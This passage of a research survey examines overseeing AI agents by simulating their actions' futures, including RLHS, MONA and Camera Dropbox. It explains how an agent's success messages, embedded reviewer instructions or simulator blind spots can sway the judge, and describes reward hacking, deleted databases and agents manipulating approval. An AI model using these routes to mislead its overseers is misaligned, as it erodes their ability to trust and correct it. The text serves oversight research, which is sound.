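# Judging an AI agent by simulating what it will do next, and how the simulated content can sway the judge

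## What it means to judge an action by simulating its future

An AI agent is a program that acts on somebody's behalf by, for example, running commands, editing files, filling in web forms or sending messages. Today it is usually a large language model with access to tools. One way to decide which of its actions should go ahead is to simulate what would follow from them. Before an action runs, a second system, the simulator, predicts its consequences. A judge, either a person or another model, then reads the prediction and gives the action a score or a verdict. Together, the simulator, the judge and any helpers are called the overseer.

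The problem with judging an action by simulating its future is that the judge evaluates the agent partly on the agent's own words. Much of what follows an agent's action is more behaviour by the same agent, so a faithful simulation contains the commands the agent would issue next and the text it would write, including its own account of how things went.

### Why look ahead at all

Some actions look fine until their consequences appear. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changes the Python version on a whole machine to get a software project running. The code now runs, and a check that considers only the current screen and the proposed action would probably approve the step. But package managers and critical services depended on the old version, and the repair may require reinstalling the system. In another, perhaps more worrying example, an agent cleans up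 old logs, and later nobody can carry out an audit. An overseer can also make the opposite mistake and reject a slow or odd-looking step whose benefit only appears later.

Letting an action run and judging what happens is often the right approach, but real trials can be slow, and some allow no second attempt. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of simulators that work in text, mentions machine-learning agents for which every trial is a training run of several hours. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, which would have left a reviewer who waited for the real consequences almost no time to intervene.

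Rehearsing an action on a copy of the real system, such as a virtual machine, falls between the two. In *False Prophets*, Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues (2026) rate such copies as more reliable than learned prediction. There seems little reason to rely on prediction where a good copy exists, but learned simulators are more flexible because they can simulate things nobody can copy, such as a customer's reply to an email.

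### One evaluation, step by step

The usual name for a learned simulator is a world model. Li and colleagues define the text version as a function that takes the current state and a candidate action and returns a written description of the next state:

s₁ = M(s₀, a₀)

Here s₀ might be the contents of a terminal window, a₀ a command, and s₁ the output the command would produce. M can be an ordinary language model with a suitable prompt, a model trained on records of real interactions, or a program.

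One call to M covers one step. To go further, something has to choose the next action, and that is the job of a policy: the rule, usually a trained model, by which an agent chooses actions. Policy and world model then take turns, and the sequence they produce is a rollout. A full evaluation goes like this:

1. The agent looks at the real state s₀ and proposes an action a₀. Nothing runs yet.
2. The world model predicts the response, s₁.
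3. The policy reads s₁ and picks a further action a₁, the world model predicts s₂, and the two alternate until they reach a set number of steps or the simulated agent declares the job finished.
4. The judge reads the rollout (a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂ and so on) and scores a₀.
5. The overseer acts on the score. It lets a₀ run, blocks it, or sends it back for revision. If the agent proposed several actions, the overseer may run the one with the highest score.

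The judge decides only on a₀ and uses the rest of the rollout as evidence about it. Each a is an output of the agent, or of a policy standing in for it, and each s is the world model's prediction based on those outputs. An error in s₁ becomes an input to every later step, which is one reason to trust long rollouts less than short ones.

Chen and colleagues distrust the chain for a similar reason, and their prototype, SafePred, makes its forecast in a single pass instead. A language model predicts the action's immediate effect and, in general terms, its effect on the whole task. The same model identifies the safety rules that the action would break, and a fixed formula turns those violations into a risk score. If every candidate action scores above a threshold, the agent must reconsider. The world model and the judge are therefore largely the same model, and no simulated agent writes a report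 at the end.

### A database migration

Consider an invented company that wants to move its customer database from an old server to a new one. It gives the job to an agent. The agent writes a script that copies every record to the new server and then switches the company's website over to the copy, and it proposes to run that script. The overseer holds the script back and produces this rollout:

| Entry in the rollout | Author |
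|---|---|
| 1. Proposed action: run the copy script and switch the website over | Agent |
| 2. System response: "1,204,118 records copied. All checks passed." | World model, repeating a message that the agent put into the script |
| 3. Command: count the records on the new server | Agent, in simulation |
| 4. System response: 1,204,118 | World model |
| 5. Command: delete the database on the old server | Agent, in simulation |
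| 6. System response: deletion complete | World model |
| 7. Status report: "Migration verified. Record counts match." | Agent, in simulation |

Suppose the new server has an unusual text setting, so the script replaces every accented letter in a customer's name or address with a question mark. The counts still match because no record is missing, so the rollout reads very well. But the action is bad, because the records are wrong and by entry 6 the only good copy no longer exists.

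The agent alone wrote four of the seven entries. Entry 2 came from both the agent and the world model. The world model reasonably predicted that a script containing the line "All checks passed" would print it, but the agent chose those words, and a judge that treats system responses as neutral evidence will give them more credit than they deserve. Entry 4 came from the world model alone, but it still answers a question the agent picked. If the simulated agent had compared the contents of a few records as well as their number, the judge might have had different evidence, provided the world model had information about the text setting, which nobody had given it.

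### Three routes of contamination

Contamination here means any route by which content from the agent distorts the evaluation of that agent.

The most familiar way to sway the judge is through the agent's text. A judge may raise the score because "Migration verified" sounds like the result of an inspection, although the report adds nothing to the matching counts in entries 2 and 4. Sway is the part of a score that comes from how the agent's content reads and not from how good the action is. One could picture it as the change in the score when somebody rewrites the report in flat language with the same facts. A stronger form than persuasion is instruction, such as a comment in the script that asks its reviewer for approval. Such a request seems too crude to work on a person, but a language model is more vulnerable to it. As Imgrund and colleagues explain, applications that use such models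 put outside data into the same context as the developer's instructions, so the model can end up following a passage that it should only weigh.

The agent's action can also mislead the world model into predicting a false future. The judge may then get the answer wrong even if it has been taught to resist rhetoric. The text setting on the new server is one example. Another, from Imgrund and colleagues, is a script that deletes leftover build files from a folder whose location it looks up in a system variable. The world model predicted the outcome as if the variable existed, as it normally does in the automated build service of the code-hosting site GitHub. On the actual machine the variable did not exist, and the script deleted system programs instead.

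Finally, search or training can pick out actions that do either of these things. Suppose the agent drafts fifty migration plans and the overseer runs the one with the highest score. Some plans score well because they are good, but others do so because the simulated report happens to be soothing or because the script touches something the world model gets wrong. Choosing the highest score favours these lucky errors along with real quality. Training on the judge's scores does the same thing more slowly, by making whatever scored well more likely next time. Selection always works through a weakness in the judge or the world model, but it can make a flaw that would rarely matter for a single proposal matter for many of the proposals that get through.

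All of this can happen without any intent to deceive. The agent in the example ran a check and reported that it passed; the word "verified" was careless but could have been honest. The clean-up script involved no bad intent either. Chen and colleagues explicitly assume agents without malice, and still find many risks to guard against, both from poor reasoning and from text that outsiders plant in the agent's surroundings. A selection procedure that keeps high-scoring actions creates pressure towards misleading content even if the agent has no notion of the judge. An overseer that screens only for bad intentions will therefore miss problems like the question marks. An agent that did set out to mislead could use the same openings deliberately, and would presumably be better at finding them.

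### Approval-directed agents and informed oversight

The idea of steering an agent by an overseer's opinion of each action goes back at least to 2014, when the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents. In his example, an agent named Arthur estimates how highly a human overseer named Hugh would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh should rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences.

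Christiano contrasted approval-directed agents with agents that pursue a goal directly. A goal-directed agent with a slightly wrong goal may work against its owners and hide the fact. If an approval-directed agent's overseer rated carelessly, Christiano hoped that the agent would mostly be lacklustre and that somebody would notice. The drawback is that this approach limits the agent's ability, because the agent, Arthur, only does what looks good to both him and his overseer, Hugh. Hugh would give a low rating to a brilliant move he couldn't appreciate.

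An early objection closely anticipated the problem of sway. It held that if Arthur searches widely enough over things to propose, the search will eventually find a proposal whose description manipulates Hugh into approving it. Reading such a proposal harms Hugh even if no one carries it out.

A later worry was that Hugh might not be able to see why an action works. Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, formalizes this worry. An overseer B gives the agent A a reward B(y) for each output y, but B really cares about another quantity, U(y). Pursuing the reward amounts to pursuing U if B's estimate is "efficient" relative to A, meaning roughly that A cannot tell in which direction B is mistaken. If A knows something about y that B does not, A may well be able to tell. This can happen even when B is smarter, because B may still not know everything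 A has learned.

Hugh could refuse every action he does not understand. That would be fairly safe, but many actions work for reasons that are hard to trace, and forbidding them all would give up much of a capable agent's usefulness. If Hugh can see an action's consequences, he can judge it without following the reasoning behind it, and Christiano later suggested using simulations for rare, high-stakes decisions. But Hugh then has to know whether the simulated result is accurate, which is difficult because Arthur wrote part of it.

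### Where simulated futures are in use

Simulation is well established in research as a way to make agents more capable. A survey by Li and colleagues sorts the work by purpose. In planning, WebDreamer uses a language model to predict the page each possible click would lead to, then takes the most promising click. SWE-World generates simulated test reports for competing software patches and picks one before anyone runs the real tests. In training, DreamGym lets agents practise against a model that generates both the environment's responses and the rewards. Simulators are also used to test finished agents, usually by playing the customer. However, one comparison in the survey, of 31 simulated users with 451 real people, found many of the simulated users too polite and forgiving to be a fair test.

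The system in that survey most similar to the evaluation loop is WAC, which is built for web tasks. Its world model predicts the outcome of each candidate action, and a judge gives its confidence with reasons. If no candidate does well enough, the agent receives the reasons and tries again. WAC differs from the evaluation loop in that it looks only one step ahead and its purpose is to finish the task.

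Simulation as a safety check is newer and much less settled. SafePred dates from February 2026. *SeerGuard* (2026) applies the idea to agents that operate mobile phones, and *DreamGuard* (2026) addresses the large amount of computation needed for a language model to look ahead before every action. These are research systems, and their self-reported results are encouraging. Chen and colleagues report safety scores above 97.6% on two benchmarks.

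Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report less favorable results in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*. They ran four models as agents with and without a compulsory forecast before each eligible action. On office-style digital tasks, the forecast improved all four models' adherence to safety boundaries by between 2.7 and 10.1 points out of 100, but used about six times as many tokens. On simulated household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe fell for three of the four. When the forecast was optional, some agents treated it as reassurance. In one run, the agent received a forecast of zero risk and went ahead without further checks.

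That is enough reason to still call the safety use a proposal. It is also only indirect evidence about contamination, because in these live tests Zhao and colleagues followed SafePred and asked for a direct forecast of risk, without a step-by-step rollout. No judge had to decide how much to trust a simulated "migration verified".

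## Deciding whether to show the judge a simulated future

In foresight evaluation, the judge works without a simulator. It reads the proposed action and whatever the agent wrote about it, predicts for itself what will happen, and gives a score. Most training on human feedback works this way, with people rating an answer before anyone has acted on it. The alternative is simulated hindsight, in which the judge sees a simulated outcome before giving a score.

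Foresight evaluation takes little effort, but the judge has to predict the future from information that comes largely from the agent. If someone asks a shopping assistant for a television with 8K resolution and it says the cheapest one has it, they will expect to be happy with the purchase and rate the assistant highly, even if the claim is false. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that training on such ratings teaches a model to create false hopes, and that showing the judge a simulated outcome removes the incentive because the judge no longer has to predict it. They compare their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of turning people's ratings into a training reward.

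### Foresight value and hindsight value

Suppose a person talks to an assistant until time k and then acts for N further steps. Liang and colleagues define what the person gets out of those steps as

U = Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ; θ), with t running from k to k + N.

Here sₜ is the state of the world at time t, aₜ is the person's action at that time, and θ stands for the person's preferences. The reward r measures how good the state and action are given those preferences, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

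Nobody knows U when the conversation ends, so a judge has to estimate it. Let z be the person's state of mind at that point, including everything the assistant has led them to believe. Let EU(s, z; θ) be the expected value of U if the world is really in state s and the person has state of mind z. There are then two ways to average over what the world might be like:

V_foresight = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from b(s | z)

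V_hindsight = E[EU(s, z; θ)], with s drawn from P(s | w)

E means the average. The term b(s | z) is the probability that the person, in state of mind z, gives to state s of the world, and P(s | w) is the probability that the world model gives to s from the information w. The two values differ only in which of these probabilities they use to compute the average. Both correctly keep z inside EU, because people who believe that a television has 8K resolution will buy it, and a good estimate has to include that purchase.

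In a made-up example, a purchase is worth 1 if the television has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and buying nothing is worth 0. The assistant says the television has 8K, and the customer is 95% sure that it does. The foresight value is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A world model working from product data gives the claim a 10% chance of being true, so the hindsight value is 0.10 − 0.90 = −0.80. If the assistant had admitted that no television qualified, the customer would have bought nothing, and both values would be 0. The lie therefore scores higher than the truth under foresight but lower under hindsight. Telling the lie more convincingly doesn't improve the hindsight score, since it only makes the bad purchase more likely.

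Liang and colleagues also prove a result about how far ahead the judge needs to see. Suppose a judge compares outcomes A and B after seeing N steps of each, and makes random mistakes but usually picks the better one. The probability of preferring A then lies within

σ(β(R_A − R_B ± γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ))).

R_A and R_B are the total discounted rewards of the two outcomes, and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible rewards for one step. β measures how consistently the judge picks the better outcome, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function that turns a difference in value into a probability. The term after the ± sign is the most that the unseen future could change the comparison. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, it is 9 when the judge sees nothing of the future, 3.1 after ten steps and about 0.05 after fifty. It is reassuring that this term shrinks as the simulation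 gets longer, but the result assumes that the steps shown are accurate and that the judge's mistakes are random, so it doesn't cover a false simulation or a judge swayed by the agent's text.

### Keeping the agent's words out of the forecast

The argument about incentives holds only if the world model's beliefs are independent of what the assistant said. If the world model is a language model, the simplest way to ensure this is to leave the conversation out of its prompt. Its forecast about the television may still be wrong, but nothing the assistant says can change it, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to distort it. Liang and colleagues point out that this holds even if the assistant's own model produces the simulation. If the prompt included the conversation, the claim about 8K resolution could raise the world model's estimate from 10% towards the customer's 95%, and hindsight value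 would become something like foresight value again.

Even with this independence, training can still lead the agent to actions that the world model overrates. This is one way simulated outcomes could bring back reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly for behaviour its designers did not want. The judge in this method sees the conversation as well as the outcome, so a charming answer might still sway any part of the score that the outcome doesn't settle.

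The condition is harder to meet for an agent that acts. Talking about a television doesn't change its resolution, but running a script changes a server, and a world model can't predict that change without reading the script. In the database migration, the agent's own success message reached the forecast through the script. An overseer can withhold the agent's explanations from the world model, but still has to show it the action.

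### Satisfied customers and bad purchases

Liang and colleagues tested the method on three kinds of advice: shopping, restaurant recommendations and online courses. In each scenario, a customer with a requirement chose among three options, and only the assistant could see a table of their prices and features. Some entries in the table were unspecified, so the assistant could guess or invent them. The assistants were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B served as the customer, the judge and the world model. Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

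The experiments measured true utility separately from satisfaction. True utility was 0 if the customer bought nothing and −1 if the purchase failed the requirement. Otherwise, it was the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable option scored 1. Satisfaction was a five-point rating, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. PPO is a training method in which the assistant keeps writing new answers and a learned reward model scores them. DPO instead trains the assistant on a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers.

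| Training | What the judge rated | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | The conversation alone | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Conversation and outcome, simulated by the 70B model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Conversation and outcome, simulated by the assistant's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
| DPO | The conversation alone | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Conversation and outcome, simulated by the 70B model | 0.35 | 0.18 |

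Assistants trained on immediate ratings left customers almost perfectly satisfied but worse off than if they had bought nothing. Simulated hindsight lowered satisfaction but led to better purchases, although the score of 0.18 is still not much above the 0 for buying nothing. Nearly all of the improvement remained when the assistant's own model simulated the outcomes, even though it was less accurate than the large model, as expected from the independence argument. The pattern was the same for restaurants and courses with Llama-3-8B.

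In a separate study, people reacted much as the simulated customers had. Liang and colleagues recruited 200 participants. Half consulted an assistant trained on immediate ratings, and the other half consulted one trained with simulated hindsight. Right after choosing a product, the two groups were about equally satisfied, at 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once buyers learned whether the product met their requirement, average satisfaction fell to 2.65 in the first group but barely changed in the second, at 3.71. True utility was −0.16 in the first group and 0.43 in the second. The regret rate, based on whether buyers wanted to return the product, was 64% in the first group and 23% in the second.

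These effects are large, but the models were small and are now old. The task also suits the method unusually well, because the judge mostly needs one fact from a product table, such as a television's resolution, and nobody has to predict how a complicated system will respond. The simulated future contains a customer's purchase but no further commands or reports from the assistant, so the experiment leaves out the part of a rollout that an agent writes itself.

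Even here, the judge could miss bad advice because of what it was shown. In the main version, which Liang and colleagues call partial hindsight, the judge learned only about the product the customer bought. In one failure, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the assistant said a $950 model was the only suitable one, although a $770 model also had adjustable racks. A judge who learns only that the $950 dishwasher has adjustable racks has no reason to object. The purchase scores 0.81 on the study's own scale, but the simulated outcome doesn't show why it falls short of 1.

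### Other cases where looking ahead helped

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) got good results in *CollabLLM* without the independence condition. They trained Llama-3.1-8B to help people write documents, code and solve mathematics problems. After each candidate reply, a language model playing the user continued the conversation for a few turns, and the reply's reward depended on how the whole conversation went. On document writing, this worked better than basing the reward on the reply alone. In a study with 201 people, the trained assistant raised user satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time users spent by 10.4%.

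The simulated user read everything the assistant wrote, so the assistant could in principle have learned to please the simulator. One reason this didn't ruin the result may be that part of the reward compared the final product with a reference answer, such as a correct solution or an existing article, and an assistant can't improve that score just by pleasing the simulated user. The rest of the reward was easier to influence this way because it included a language model's rating of how engaging the conversation was. For document writing, the version with the highest engagement score got 92 out of 100, compared with 62 for a well-prompted but untrained assistant, while its overlap with the reference article was only slightly higher, at 36.8 compared with 35.0. The users' satisfaction suggests that the engagement was at least partly real.

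For safety checks, the comparison most favourable to simulation comes from Chen and colleagues. They compared their forecasting system, SafePred, with HarmonyGuard, which uses the same underlying model but judges only the current state. On tasks with delayed risks, the agent obeyed the safety rules 100% of the time with SafePred and 93.2% of the time with either HarmonyGuard or no guard. We would expect this result if foresight makes the difference, but the percentages are consistent with a set of 44 tasks, so the gap would be three tasks. A general safety prompt also reached 100%, though the agent then completed almost nothing. In attacks that cause immediate harm, SafePred correctly labelled individual steps as safe or unsafe 90.6% of the time, compared with 89.5% for HarmonyGuard.

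### When the simulation adds little

*Augur* (Khedar, Malhotra and Karn, 2026) reports the most direct test of whether a judge decides better after seeing a simulation. The Augur system, built at PayPal, simulates public reaction to a product or policy change. It reads documents about the change, invents people the change might affect, and has them post and reply over several rounds. A language model then recommends shipping the change, revising it, delaying it, releasing it to some groups only, or shipping it with measures to limit the harm. Khedar and colleagues collected fifty real episodes with known outcomes, ten for each recommendation.

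Four models judged every episode twice, once from its title and once from the title plus the simulation. Before running the test, Khedar and colleagues decided to count the simulation as helpful only if it raised average accuracy by at least 6 percentage points and, for most of the models, corrected more wrong judgments than it introduced.

| Judge | Title only | With simulation | Cases fixed | Cases broken |
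|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 46% | 66% | 15 | 5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 52% | 56% | 6 | 4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48% | 50% | 7 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84% | 80% | 4 | 6 |

Khedar and colleagues found an average gain of 5.5 points, which was a null result under their own rule. Almost all of the gain came from GPT-5.2; the other three models gained less than one point on average. They conclude that a simulation helps most when the judge knows little and adds nothing when the judge already does well.

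That is plausible, but the test may overstate the simulation's benefit. Augur built its simulated reactions from documents that the title-only judge was not given, so some of GPT-5.2's gain could come from ordinary facts about the change. Opus's high score from titles alone is also hard to interpret, because Opus helped to assign the correct answers and may also have recognised some of these public episodes. Its accuracy with the simulation differed by 12 points between two supposedly identical runs, more than twice the average effect.

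Even a fairly accurate forecast can fail to improve a verdict, and poor simulations don't seem to explain the weak result. In 16 episodes where the real public reaction was available, the simulated public anticipated between 67% and 90% of the concerns people had raised, depending on which model did the rating.

Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, came to a similar conclusion using simulations that were always accurate. They gave nine vision-language models grid puzzles, navigation problems and robot tasks, and let each model try moves in an exact copy of the environment before acting. Average success fell for six models, rose slightly for two and stayed the same for one. GPT-4o, for example, dropped from 40% to 36%, while GPT-5 rose from 47% to 48%. Requiring models to use the simulation lowered average performance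 on every task.

According to Qian and colleagues, the models often planned again after each simulation without making progress. On questions about images, where a video generator supplied the simulation, the models tended to use it to confirm their first guess. The generator could then produce a plausible picture of a wrong guess. The suggested remedy is to simulate several rival guesses and compare them, which an overseer could also do.

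The limit on moves may explain some of the decline. In the procedure Qian and colleagues describe, simulated moves count towards the same limit as real ones, so a model that simulates a lot has fewer moves left to finish the task. An overseer that runs simulations separately would not have this problem. The agents in the study were also checking their own plans, and newer models may be better at this. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that a judge will use a rollout well just because the rollout is correct.

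A simulation can be much less useful when other people's decisions are unknown. In *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained world models on records of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and reveal them together. Given everyone's orders, their 8-billion-parameter model exactly predicted the next board 65.1% of the time. Given only one player's orders, its accuracy was 20.8%. When the other players' orders were known, using the simulation to choose the best of ten candidate moves worked nearly as well as using the game's real rules. When they were unknown, it brought almost no benefit, although the world model still predicted one. Plans also succeeded more often in the simulation than in the game. The experiment included no persuasive text, so uncertainty about other people's decisions is enough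 to make a simulated future look too good.

An apparent benefit may also have little to do with the forecast. Zhao and colleagues replaced the predictions in their safety check with irrelevant material. The agent, running on Qwen3.5-27B, then scored 3.5 points higher on safety than with the normal predictions, but 10.5 points lower on task completion. Reversing the predictions raised safety to 90.1 out of 100 but cut task completion to 13.7, since an agent that hardly does anything breaks few rules. Even testing each action in a sandbox, a separate copy of the environment where the action had real effects, gave a safety score of 84.7, about the same as the 85.1 with ordinary predictions. So part of the apparent benefit of foresight in such systems may come from interrupting the agent and making it more hesitant.

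### When a simulated future is worth showing

A simulation helps most when the verdict depends on a consequence the judge would otherwise miss and the world model has information about that consequence that did not come from the agent. In the database migration, the text setting on the new server is such information. If the overseer reads the setting from the server and passes it to the world model, the rollout can show customers' names full of question marks, a problem the judge might never have thought of when reading the script. Without the setting, the judge is probably worse off than with no rollout, because the rollout makes a guess that the copy succeeded look like an observation. Li and colleagues also warn of the opposite mistake, in which a judge working from a wrongly predicted state rejects a correct action.

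The outcome should also depend mainly on the action and on conditions someone can check. Copying records between two known servers is a good candidate for simulation. An email telling customers about the move is more like Diplomacy, since its effect depends on what many other people decide. A single rollout shows only one way they might respond. Several rollouts with different replies would at least let the judge see how much the result varies.

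The simulated outcome shown to the judge has to include whatever could make the action bad, and the dishwasher example shows how easily something gets left out. A database migration can look successful at first and still be a poor choice because a slower plan would have kept the old database for another month. To recognize this, the judge also needs to see the likely result of the slower plan.

A judge that already gets a class of decisions right has little need for a rollout, which takes computation and gives the agent's words another way to reach the judge. Testing a particular judge with and without rollouts, on past actions whose results are known, would show whether it needs them. Both versions should receive the same facts about the server, so that any improvement from the rollout isn't due to facts that a sentence could have supplied. A third version with an irrelevant rollout would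 show how much of any improvement is just extra caution.

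## Choosing whose behaviour to simulate

The agent itself is the obvious choice to take the later steps of a rollout, since it will take them for real if its action goes ahead. An overseer could also use a frozen copy of the agent, which is no longer being trained, or a different model that the developers have more reason to trust. The overseer could also simulate how it would finish the task itself.

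The choice changes what the agent gains by influencing those later steps. Suppose the agent in the database migration is still in training, and its reward depends on how the rollout ends. If the same agent takes the later steps, training can teach it both to write a script that prints "All checks passed" and to count the records and look no further after seeing such a message. A frozen copy can't learn its part, but its reactions are fixed, so if a certain message usually stops it from checking further, training will favour scripts that print that message. A trusted model or a human overseer would probably check more carefully, so a plan that relies on careless checking would fail more often. They would still read what the script printed, and the agent would gain by finding words that steer them.

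A substitute that is more careful than the agent can also make the forecast less accurate. A trusted model might compare a few customers' names, notice the question marks and restore the records from the old server. The rollout ends well, so the judge approves the script, but the real agent then deletes the old database without checking any names. The overseer can guard against this by judging the deletion separately when the agent proposes it.

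### A short-sighted agent and a far-sighted overseer

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) analyse what agents gain by influencing later steps. They propose a training method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, that removes much of this gain. The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because training adjusts each action using only that action's reward. The overseer provides foresight by approving actions that look useful for the rest of the task.

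In ordinary reinforcement learning, the best action a in state sᵢ is the one that maximizes

r(sᵢ, a) + E[Σ γʲ⁻ⁱ r(sⱼ, aⱼ)], with j running from i + 1 to T.

Here r(sᵢ, a) is the reward for the action itself. The rest is the average discounted reward from all later steps, up to the last step T. MONA drops the later rewards and maximizes

rᴵ(sᵢ, a) + rᴬ(sᵢ, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task.

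An ordinary agent can stumble on a strategy that nobody understands, and if the final reward is high, training will reinforce every step that led there. Under MONA, a step towards such a strategy gets no extra reward unless the overseer can see some use for it. The method therefore targets multi-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as an undesired strategy whose high return depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. The overseer only has to avoid rewarding the preparatory steps and doesn't need to detect the hack itself.

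This has the same drawback as Christiano's approval-directed agents, which is that it rules out good strategies as well as bad ones when the overseer can't follow them. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought it was a blunder, so an overseer would have had no reason to approve it, but it turned out to be brilliant.

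### What the agent still has reason to influence

The formal result about MONA concerns control incentives. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which arrows lead from the agent's decision to whatever it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if arrows lead from its decision, through that variable, to a quantity that training maximizes.

Ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize all the later rewards, so an agent choosing aᵢ has an incentive to control every state and reward from step i to the end of the task. A MONA agent has an incentive to control only rᵢᴵ, rᵢᴬ and sᵢ, which in this diagram is the state that the action directly affects. The action still affects later states and rewards, but those don't affect any reward that counts towards that action.

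The approval rᵢᴬ remains on the list, so Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval, for example by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. The agent must do this within a single step, but MONA does nothing to prevent flattery or a misleading success message. Farquhar and colleagues would allow the agent to explain its action before the overseer decides, but they note that this can make single-step reward hacking more likely. The theorem also does not guarantee good behaviour, because the agent might set up a later trick for some other reason even though training no longer rewards it for doing so.

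The theorem also assumes that approval doesn't depend on later states, and a rollout breaks that assumption. If the overseer calculates rᴬ from simulated states, those states lie on a path between the action and the approval. By the same criterion, the agent then has an incentive to control them, including any text that the simulated policy will read.

The size of a step matters because everything within one step stays open to manipulation. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate and too small to do unacceptable damage. The migration script is too large a step by this standard because it copies the records and switches the website over in a single action. An overseer could require a separate proposal for the switch.

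### Testing the short horizon

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash write ten test cases for a programming problem and then write code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests, then code that passed them without solving the problem. MONA used the same rewards for each step, but didn't count points from the coding step towards the reward for writing the tests. The agent still sometimes tried trivial tests, but writing them earned no extra reward for making the coding step easier. It earned less in total than with ordinary reinforcement learning, but did better on tests it had not seen.

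A gridworld called Camera Dropbox allowed longer plans. The agent gets a point for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can score more by blocking the camera with a box and then pushing both boxes in. An agent with a horizon of one step, guided by approval based on the intended behaviour, didn't learn to block the camera. Blocking became more common as the horizon grew. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, so a poor overseer creates pressure to lengthen the horizon and lose some of the protection against blocking.

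In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) checked the published result files for a neural-network version of this experiment. The ordinary agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent never hacked the reward and behaved as intended in 99.9% of episodes. These figures come from the original runs, so they are not an independent replication.

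The new part of the study replaced the original experiment's perfect approval, calculated from a known good policy, with approval learned by a model. Heath trained one classifier to predict intended behaviour and another to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the reward. The best version with calibrated predictions again produced no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. It had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The study doesn't show whether learned approval would hold up under full training, and it didn't test approval based on rollouts.

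### Six ways to construct approval

Farquhar and colleagues list six ways for an overseer to arrive at its approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Applied to the database migration, with an engineer as the overseer, they look like this:

1. The overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself. The engineer reads the script, imagines comparing the two databases and retiring the old server, and approves the script if it would help with that.
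2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what the agent would do. The engineer asks whether a copied database and a switched website would leave the agent in a good position.
3. The overseer hands the prediction to something more capable, such as a research team or a prediction market. Database specialists bet on whether the company will accept the migration, and their odds become the approval.
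4. The overseer carries out the later steps in an accurate simulator, or in the real environment, and bases its approval on the result. The engineer runs the script on copies of both servers and takes over from there.
5. The agent carries out the later steps in a simulator. This produces the rollout in which the agent counts the records, deletes the old database and reports success.
6. The agent finishes the task in the real environment, and the overseer calculates approval from the final reward as ordinary reinforcement learning would. By then the only good copy of the records has gone.

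In foresight evaluation, the overseer predicts the action's value. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The engineer has to think of the text setting without help, but no simulated agent produces a cheerful status report that could mislead them.

Delegation adds expertise but also a new weakness. The specialists may know that the company accepts any migration whose record counts match. They could then give the script excellent odds even if they suspect that it garbles names, because they are betting on whether the company will accept the migration, not on how good it is. Farquhar and colleagues describe the same problem with a market that predicts an agent's reward.

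If the engineer takes the later steps, the agent can't rely on a partner who shares its habits, so it no longer benefits from starting tricks that the engineer would almost never complete. But a script could print a message saying that the old server is now safe to delete, and the engineer might delete it. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an agent can still gain by taking the first step of a reward hack and nudging the overseer into unknowingly finishing it.

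When the agent takes the later steps in a perfect simulator, its incentives are much the same as in ordinary reinforcement learning. The only remaining protection comes from gaps in the simulator, since the agent gains nothing by exploiting a feature of the real server that the simulator lacks. These gaps are an odd thing to rely on, because most of the effort in building a simulator goes into closing them.

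In theory, assuming that somebody else will finish the job need not hold an agent back much. Suppose approval equals the average future reward if an expert policy took over after the agent's next action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained MONA agent then earns at least as much reward as the expert from any starting state. At each step the agent picks the best action assuming the expert will finish, and doing this repeatedly can't do worse than copying the expert. But the theorem covers only measured reward, so if the measure is a matching record count, it guarantees only that the agent will be at least as good as the expert at making the counts match.

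### The loan experiment

Another MONA experiment provides the clearest evidence about rollouts. Gemini 1.5 Flash acted as a loan officer. It read an application and summarized the relevant factors, then accepted or rejected the loan based only on the summary. The designers wanted it to ignore the applicant's nationality, so a monitoring model penalized summaries that mentioned or hinted at it.

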